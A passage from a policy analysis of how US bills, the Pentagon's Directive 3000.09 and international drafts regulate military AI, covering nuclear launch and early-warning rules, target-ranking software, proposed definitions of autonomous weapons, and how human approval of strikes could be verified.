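The studies therefore cannot show how often a real staff would escalate. They give good reason to test the complete system, with its own instructions, documents and software, before using it in a crisis. As with the ranker, a fair trial would compare staffs with and without the system, looking at the options they present and the actions their commanders choose. Until then, a headquarters could at least ask the system each question several times and show the commander any disagreement among the answers.

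### Nuclear weapons and the launch decision

Governments have drawn a separate boundary for nuclear weapons at the decision to launch. On November 16, 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but North Korea and Israel, have made some form of this commitment. The Biden-Xi statement did not define human control, provide for inspections, or mention early warning.

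The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions on nuclear use. Read literally, "informing" includes early warning, but an officer might satisfy the requirement just by looking at the software's assessment before passing it on. According to MeriTalk, Pentagon policy already prohibits removing humans from decisions on nuclear use, and Senator Schiff's bill would write that prohibition into law.

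Congress adopted a weaker rule in the defence act for fiscal 2025. AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* makes it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions. Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD’s AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) linked this policy to the position Biden shared with China. Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the provision, says in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that it ensures final authorisation stays with humans. That overstates the section, which states a policy and does not prohibit anything.

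The Senate Armed Services Committee's 2026 defence bill would ban using AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", the Arms Control Association reports. Senator Ed Markey and three members of the House, including the Republican Ken Buck, sought such a ban in 2023.

Senator Elissa Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* prohibits using AI "for the execution of launching or detonating a nuclear weapon". If the president ordered a strike and an AI system then checked the order and sent it to the missile crews, the committee's ban might allow this because a person made the decision, but Slotkin's probably would not because the AI would be helping to execute the strike.

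Senator Gillibrand's bill, which is before the U.S. Congress, goes furthest. It would ban the use of AI both to execute a launch and for "the selection of targets for the use of a nuclear weapon". The committee did not adopt the targeting ban. Gillibrand, Slotkin and Mark Kelly, who all had their own AI bills, were among the nine senators who voted against the committee's bill, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Summary* (2026). Their votes do not show what they thought of the nuclear clause, since the committee's bill covers the whole defence budget.

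| Text | AI and launch | AI and nuclear targeting | AI and early warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden-Xi statement, 2024 | Humans control the decision | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Section 1638, in force | Policy of requiring human action | Not mentioned, but planning tools welcomed | Welcomed, with care |
| Slotkin bill | Execution banned | Not banned | Not banned |
| Senate committee bill | Decision banned | Not banned | Not banned |
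| Gillibrand bill | Execution banned | Selection banned | Allowed, probably with senior approval |

*Gillibrand Introduces Groundbreaking New Bill* (2026), from Senator Gillibrand's office, describes an "absolute prohibition" on using AI to choose targets or launch. But the bill allows AI to support "prioritization" and "recommendations". If a program ranked missile silos and an officer picked ten from the list, the Pentagon could defend the ranking as permitted advice, while opponents could argue that the program had chosen the targets, which the bill bans. Programs that rank targets raise the same problem in conventional war.

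The bill would require approval for other nuclear uses. An under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs would have to confirm in writing that the Pentagon had tested a "high-consequence" application, reviewed its legality, prepared fallback procedures and arranged to keep records. The bill's definition of that term mentions nuclear command, control and communications. González, a critic quoted by Responsible Statecraft, considers it misleading to say the bill would "prohibit" military AI when one official could approve such uses. That criticism is fair for early warning, but the bans on launch and target selection have no exception for a senior official's approval. Confusingly, the bill also lists the banned uses among those that need approval.

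### Should early warning and planning stay on the permitted side?

There are good reasons to permit support systems. Early-warning networks already use software to filter signals from satellites and radars, so a ban on all automation would be unworkable, and a ban on AI alone would be hard to define. Better software might recognise a false alarm sooner, leaving the president more time. Section 1638 also mentions stronger security for warning networks and planning that reduces collateral damage. Nuclear planners usually work long before a crisis, so they have time to check a program's suggestions, unlike an officer facing an incoming missile.

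The main argument that support systems can cause escalation is that a human decision depends on the information behind it. If the software reports an attack that is not happening, the president could follow every rule on human control and still launch by mistake. Planning software can also limit the president's choices by leaving an option out.

Early warning is also difficult because nuclear attacks are so rare that even an accurate system's alarms can be mostly false. In an invented example, suppose the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, and a system detects 99.9% of attacks and gives a false alarm on only one day in 10,000. An alarm then has only about a 1% chance of being real. If a crisis raises the daily chance of attack to one in 1,000, the same alarm is about 91% likely to be real. Staff who overestimate the danger, perhaps because other software has exaggerated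 the enemy's preparations, will therefore find a false alarm convincing.

Nobody can measure these figures well for an AI system, because no country has ever suffered a nuclear missile attack. Developers have to use simulated attacks, missile tests and past false alarms instead. The United States tries to confirm a warning with two independent kinds of sensor, satellites and radar. If one model combines the data from both before an officer sees either, a single fault in it could defeat that check.

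In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve far more. He could reason this way because the system showed how many missiles it had detected. An officer who received only a combined probability of attack would have had less reason to question it.

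## Where else could the line be drawn?

The Soviet warning system that Petrov distrusted carried no warhead, so neither Directive 3000.09 nor the CCW draft would have covered it. Five main proposals would bring more support software under special rules, mostly through the revised directive and the defence act for fiscal 2027, both of which are unfinished. In *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, published by the Center for American Progress on October 22, 2026, Allison McManus was still urging lawmakers to add safeguards to the act.

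### Count the software as a weapon

Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of CSIS want the directive to define an autonomous weapon system as "any agent" that needs no further human intervention, after someone has activated it, to select targets and engage them. The agent could be a munition or the software that commands munitions. This would keep the directive's existing test but stop officials from applying it only to physical weapons.

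Bondar and Mande draw their evidence from Ukraine, where drones carry out roughly 80% of strike missions on both sides. A force that flies hundreds of drones at once needs software to assign tasks and keep the drones apart. If that software also comes to choose the targets, each drone will have little more control over what it hits than an artillery shell does, and a review of the drone alone won't cover the targeting decision. They add that NSPM-11 requires AI systems to be controllable, as well as the munitions they direct.

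The target ranker would stay outside this definition as long as an officer approves each strike, because approval counts as further intervention. But a unit could connect the ranker to a robotic launcher and change one setting so that the ranker sends the launcher every target that nobody rejects within 30 seconds. The ranker would then be an autonomous weapon system, even though the officer could still stop a strike.

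Bondar and Mande describe the effect of their definition more broadly than its wording supports. They write that the directive would cover any agent in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". That description fits the ranker even if an officer approves every entry, and at a stretch it fits the supply planner. Lawyers would presumably follow the definition instead, since it sets the test.

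The proposal's main weakness is that it would miss the best-known cases of harm linked to support software, because people approved those strikes. Going by published accounts, Lavender and Maven would both have stayed outside the new definition. The proposal could also be awkward to administer. If the Pentagon bought something like Delta, gave it authority to strike and treated it as one weapon system, reviewers would have to decide whether each new type of drone required another senior review. Bondar and Mande want the United States to start experimenting with autonomy now, and frequent reviews could slow those experiments.

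### Put human judgment into statute

Michael Horowitz suggested to NOTUS that Congress enshrine "the centrality of the human" in decisions to use force, which would not change the definition of a weapon.

The case for a statute is easy to make while the directive is under revision. *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), sent by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation to the Senate and House armed services committees, points out that the Pentagon can rewrite the directive at any time without a vote in Congress. It also objects that nobody has defined the directive's standard of human judgment. A statute would stop the Pentagon from changing the rules on its own, but it would not necessarily define that standard. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares six Senate bills and finds no comprehensive definition of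 meaningful human control in any of them. Senator Kelly's bill comes closest, because it would require commanders and operators to understand the context in which a weapon is operating.

On July 17, the Republican Tom Barrett and the Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs introduced a House bill on the same subject, H.R. 9729 (Office of Congressman Tom Barrett, *Barrett, Beyer, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Bill To Require Human Oversight*, 2026). The bill, the *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), keeps the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon system and adds a second category, the "artificial intelligence-enabled system", without defining it. The Pentagon would have to identify the people responsible for authorising, supervising and ending any use of force that involves either kind of system. The bill exempts missile defence.

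For intentionally lethal uses, the bill accepts "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop". Because of the "or", an operator who only watches might be enough. A stricter rule, lasting five years, would require the person using the system to verify every target with a secondary source, or with data that did not come exclusively from AI. An officer using the ranker could do this by opening the drone video. For the area-search drone, the rule might amount to a five-year ban, because nobody is watching when the drone finds its tank.

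It is less clear that the rule would have prevented the Minab strike. The Defense Intelligence Agency's record of the base was out of date, but there is no indication that AI produced it, so a planner could have cited it as the required data. If the law had required a recent source independent of the one behind the recommendation, the planner would have had to look at new imagery.

Statutes are also slow to change, which is a problem if Senator Rounds is right that AI policies become outdated within months. The five-year limit partly addresses this problem. The bill would require the Pentagon to report, within a year, how much the new procedures had prevented or delayed the use of force, which would give Congress some evidence of the law's drawbacks.

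### Attach duties to each step of the kill chain

A rule could attach duties to what software does, so that nominating a target carries the same obligations whatever the seller calls the product. No current text sets duties for every step, but one House provision moves in that direction. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would give the Pentagon a year to update its policies on weapons and on AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" about using force. The uses it names are operational planning, target development, weaponeering (matching weapons to targets) and recommending engagements.

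In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, says planners once used software to propose a way of striking a given target but now also ask it what to attack and with what. He calls this a "big change." People on a conventional planning staff have different expertise and check one another, but it is almost impossible to see how an AI system weighed the factors they would consider.

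Other proponents use broader wording. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) defines "AI-LAWS" by whether they use machine learning for targeting, advising or decision-making. It argues that rules designed for older, rule-based weapons do not suit systems that learn. But calling advisory systems lethal autonomous weapons would confuse the Geneva talks, and the definition would miss a target-ranking system built from hand-written rules. The Debrief's *We Must Act Now* describes a bill, apparently Senator Schiff's, that would set standards for military AI that identifies, recommends, prioritises or engages targets. The bill would require a named accountable commander only for engagements with autonomous or semi-autonomous weapons.

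Rules based on function would suit missions that divide the work between people and machines. In Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, Ukraine used quadcopters to attack airfields deep inside Russia. Noah Tan writes in Just Security that operators selected the final targets on their screens, while the drones could identify and prioritise targets by computer vision and keep flying after losing the radio link. A rule about prioritising targets would apply to the drones' software even though people selected the final ones.

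The steps are hard to separate. Maven contributes to nearly all of them, and a single detection model can help find a tank, track it and judge whether the strike destroyed it. The House wording is also very broad. If the supply planner forecasts that a battery will run out of shells and the commander postpones an attack as a result, the planner has materially influenced an operational decision about using force, though few people would want to regulate it like a target list.

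### Set stricter duties where the harm could be greater

The same House provision would let the Pentagon sort systems by "mission context, autonomy, human involvement, and operational consequence", with more demanding testing and training as the risk rose. Just Security reports that the Senate committee's bill would sort autonomous weapons and targeting AI into two tiers by how much human judgment they need to limit risks to life. Britain's JSP 936 already takes a similar approach.

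This approach suits support software because the harm depends heavily on how people use it. Requirements for the image detector could be light when analysts use it to count parked lorries and strict when its detections go straight onto a strike list. Nuclear early-warning software could go into the strictest category even though it doesn't nominate targets or fire weapons.

Officials have to estimate the harm beforehand, though, and the office that wants to field a system has a reason to estimate low. They also have to choose between measuring the risk per strike and the total harm. In an invented example, suppose the area-search drone has a 10% chance of hitting the wrong vehicle, while 2% of the ranker's proposals are wrong and reviewers catch none of the errors. The drone's strike is five times as likely to hit the wrong target, but the drone can strike only once. If the ranker proposes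 1,000 strikes, 20 will be wrong. A category based on the risk of a single strike would still put the stricter duties on the drone.

Senator Slotkin's bill contains one measurable threshold, and it has this weakness. The secretary of defense could waive the bill's ban on autonomous weapons that use lethal force without appropriate human judgment only in extraordinary circumstances and only if the system's error rate was no higher than a human operator's.

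### Write separate rules for decision support

A government could instead leave its weapon rules unchanged and write separate rules for software that advises. The ICRC's recommendations on decision support take this approach. Such rules could be structured along the lines of Wood and colleagues, who treat intelligence processing, target nomination and AI in weapons as distinct uses with distinct problems. They argue for asking whether particular uses of military AI are acceptable rather than whether military AI is acceptable in general. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) makes a related argument about weapons alone, favoring an adaptable family of definitions over a single one.

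The House provision leaves room for separate rules, because it lists weapons and decision support in different paragraphs and lets the Pentagon write policies in addition to the directive. Senator Gillibrand's bill would send uncertain or anomalous outputs to a person for further review, a safeguard that suits advice better than munitions. If the ranker was only 55% confident that a vehicle was a rocket launcher, it would have to flag the entry instead of listing it beside the others. The safeguard would not catch a wrong label that the model gave with high confidence.

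Separate rules for autonomous weapons and military support systems could work well for both. A drone needs limits on where and how long it can fly, while an officer reading a ranked list from a support system needs to know how old the information is. Drafters also would not have to broaden the meaning of "weapon" or reopen the definition that states have spent years negotiating in Geneva.

A separate rulebook for support AI would still need a boundary with the weapon rules. The ranker with the 30-second timer would fall under the weapon rules with the timer on and the support rules with it off, unless both applied. The support rules could also be weaker or easier to withdraw, as the White House's 2024 framework was.

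### The five test systems compared

The entries for function, consequence and separate rules are estimates, because no text has yet settled those categories in detail.

| Rule | Supply planner | Image detector | Target ranker | Operator-assigned drone | Area-search drone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Outside | Covered only inside a weapon | Probably outside | Covered, no senior review | Covered, two senior approvals |
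| US export controls | Commerce, if it has civilian customers too | Commerce, unless made for intelligence | Probably Munitions List | Munitions List | Munitions List |
| CCW draft | Outside | Covered only inside an autonomous weapon | Outside while an officer approves | Outside | Covered |
| Software as a weapon | Outside | Covered only as part of an autonomous system | Outside while an officer approves | Semi-autonomous, as now | Autonomous, as now |
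| Human judgment in statute (H.R. 9729) | Probably outside | Covered if a strike relies on it | Second check on each target for five years | Operator's video probably meets the check | Probably unusable for five years |
| Duties by function | Possibly covered as planning | Duties for finding targets | Duties for nominating targets | Duties for tracking and engaging | Duties for every step it performs |
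| Duties by consequence | Usually light | Depends on use | Strict | Strict | Strictest if measured per strike |
| Separate support rules | Light duties or none | Rules for intelligence processing | Rules for target recommendations | Weapon rules | Weapon rules |

The proposals change little for the operator-assigned drone. Four of the five would add duties for the ranker. The exception is widening the weapon definition, which adds nothing as long as an officer approves each strike.

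### The cost of a wide line

The directive can cover a system without requiring senior review, but widening its autonomous category would send more systems to senior officials. Suppose a very broad definition brought in 100 support programs that each changed once a month, or 1,200 changes a year. If one in 20 needed a new senior review, the same few officials would have 60 more cases a year. They would probably either delay the updates or approve them without much reading. Delay can also harm civilians, for instance if it holds up an update that helps the image detector recognise ambulances.

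Bill Bender, a retired general and former Air Force chief information officer, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that AI in mission planning "begs for legislative oversight". But he warned against unnecessary constraints, and expects it will be hard to loosen restrictions promptly as the tools improve.

The House Armed Services Committee text is meant to avoid a backlog of approvals. It ties approval to a system's category, calls for procedures to field changed software quickly, and does not require current operations to stop while officials write the new policy. A neighbouring section sets a goal of putting new AI systems on the department's shared platforms within 30 days of public release. Rules that cover many systems can therefore still allow fast deployment. But the text lets the Pentagon decide which requirements are "appropriate", so the rules could end up requiring very little.

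### The cost of a narrow line

Tan warns that contractors will describe their products in whatever terms win contracts, even if this leaves soldiers unsure what the systems do. Under the current directive, a company that calls its ranker "decision support" avoids the requirements for auditable data and for realistic testing against an adaptive enemy. A rival that sells the same functions as part of a weapon must meet both requirements, and its product will probably take longer to reach soldiers.

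A company could also sell the ranker separately from the connector that links it to a launcher, as an exporter might to avoid an arms licence. A military unit that joined the two and turned off the approval step would have built an autonomous weapon, perhaps without anyone asking for a review. Rules based on function handle this better, because the ranker would already be subject to requirements before anyone bought the connector.

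Rules that cover targeting software can still leave a gap if they focus on the final decision. According to Just Security, there seems to be little added risk when an analyst uses AI to sort satellite images and then verifies the results, but the risk is less clear when AI nominates targets or analyzes people's daily movements. The Senate bills provide little guidance on those earlier stages.

### Who could verify an approval step?

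Several of these proposals depend on whether a person approves each strike, which an outsider can rarely see. STM, the Turkish maker of the Kargu-2 drone, says a human operator carries out its precision strikes. A 2021 UN report described the drone's possible use in Libya against supply convoys and retreating fighters, without a data connection to its operator. Tan notes that some analysts concluded the drone had been fully autonomous, which STM disputes. If the drone could fly either autonomously or under an operator's control, wreckage alone would not show which mode it had used.

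Engineers can make an approval step easier to inspect. For example, a robotic launcher could accept fire orders only if they carried a digital signature made with an officer's personal key. An inspector could test this by sending an unsigned order, with no live ammunition loaded, and checking whether the launcher rejected it. A rejection would show that the launcher requires a signature, but not that the officer had looked at the target. Hurried staff could leave the card holding the officer's key in the machine or write a script that signed every order.

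Investigators need records to find out whether officers are making decisions. The Senate committee's bill and Kelly's would both require the Pentagon to keep records of targeting, and Gillibrand's would require documentation and audits for high-consequence AI. Just Security objects that the bills give little guidance on what investigators would need to reconstruct a decision made with AI. The ranker's log would have to show whether the approval step was switched on and how the officer reviewed each entry. The unit under review should not be able to edit the log.

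The unit's commander could check such logs every day but may care more about speed. The Pentagon's operational testers are more independent, but they usually see a system in trials, when staff know somebody is watching. An inspector general with access to classified networks could compare the trial logs with wartime logs. If officers spent 10 minutes on each target in the trial and 20 seconds in the war, the trial results would no longer be good evidence that human review was working.

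Congress would see less. The House provision would require reports twice a year through 2032, listing which systems and uses the Pentagon had approved, restricted or suspended. The committees could learn that the Pentagon had approved the ranker for artillery targeting on condition that an officer checked each entry, but they would need a sample of the logs to learn whether officers did so.

Foreign governments would have the most trouble checking compliance. Without access to the logs, they might have to rely on demonstrations of equipment such as the launcher that rejects unsigned orders, and an army could install different software within hours of passing one.
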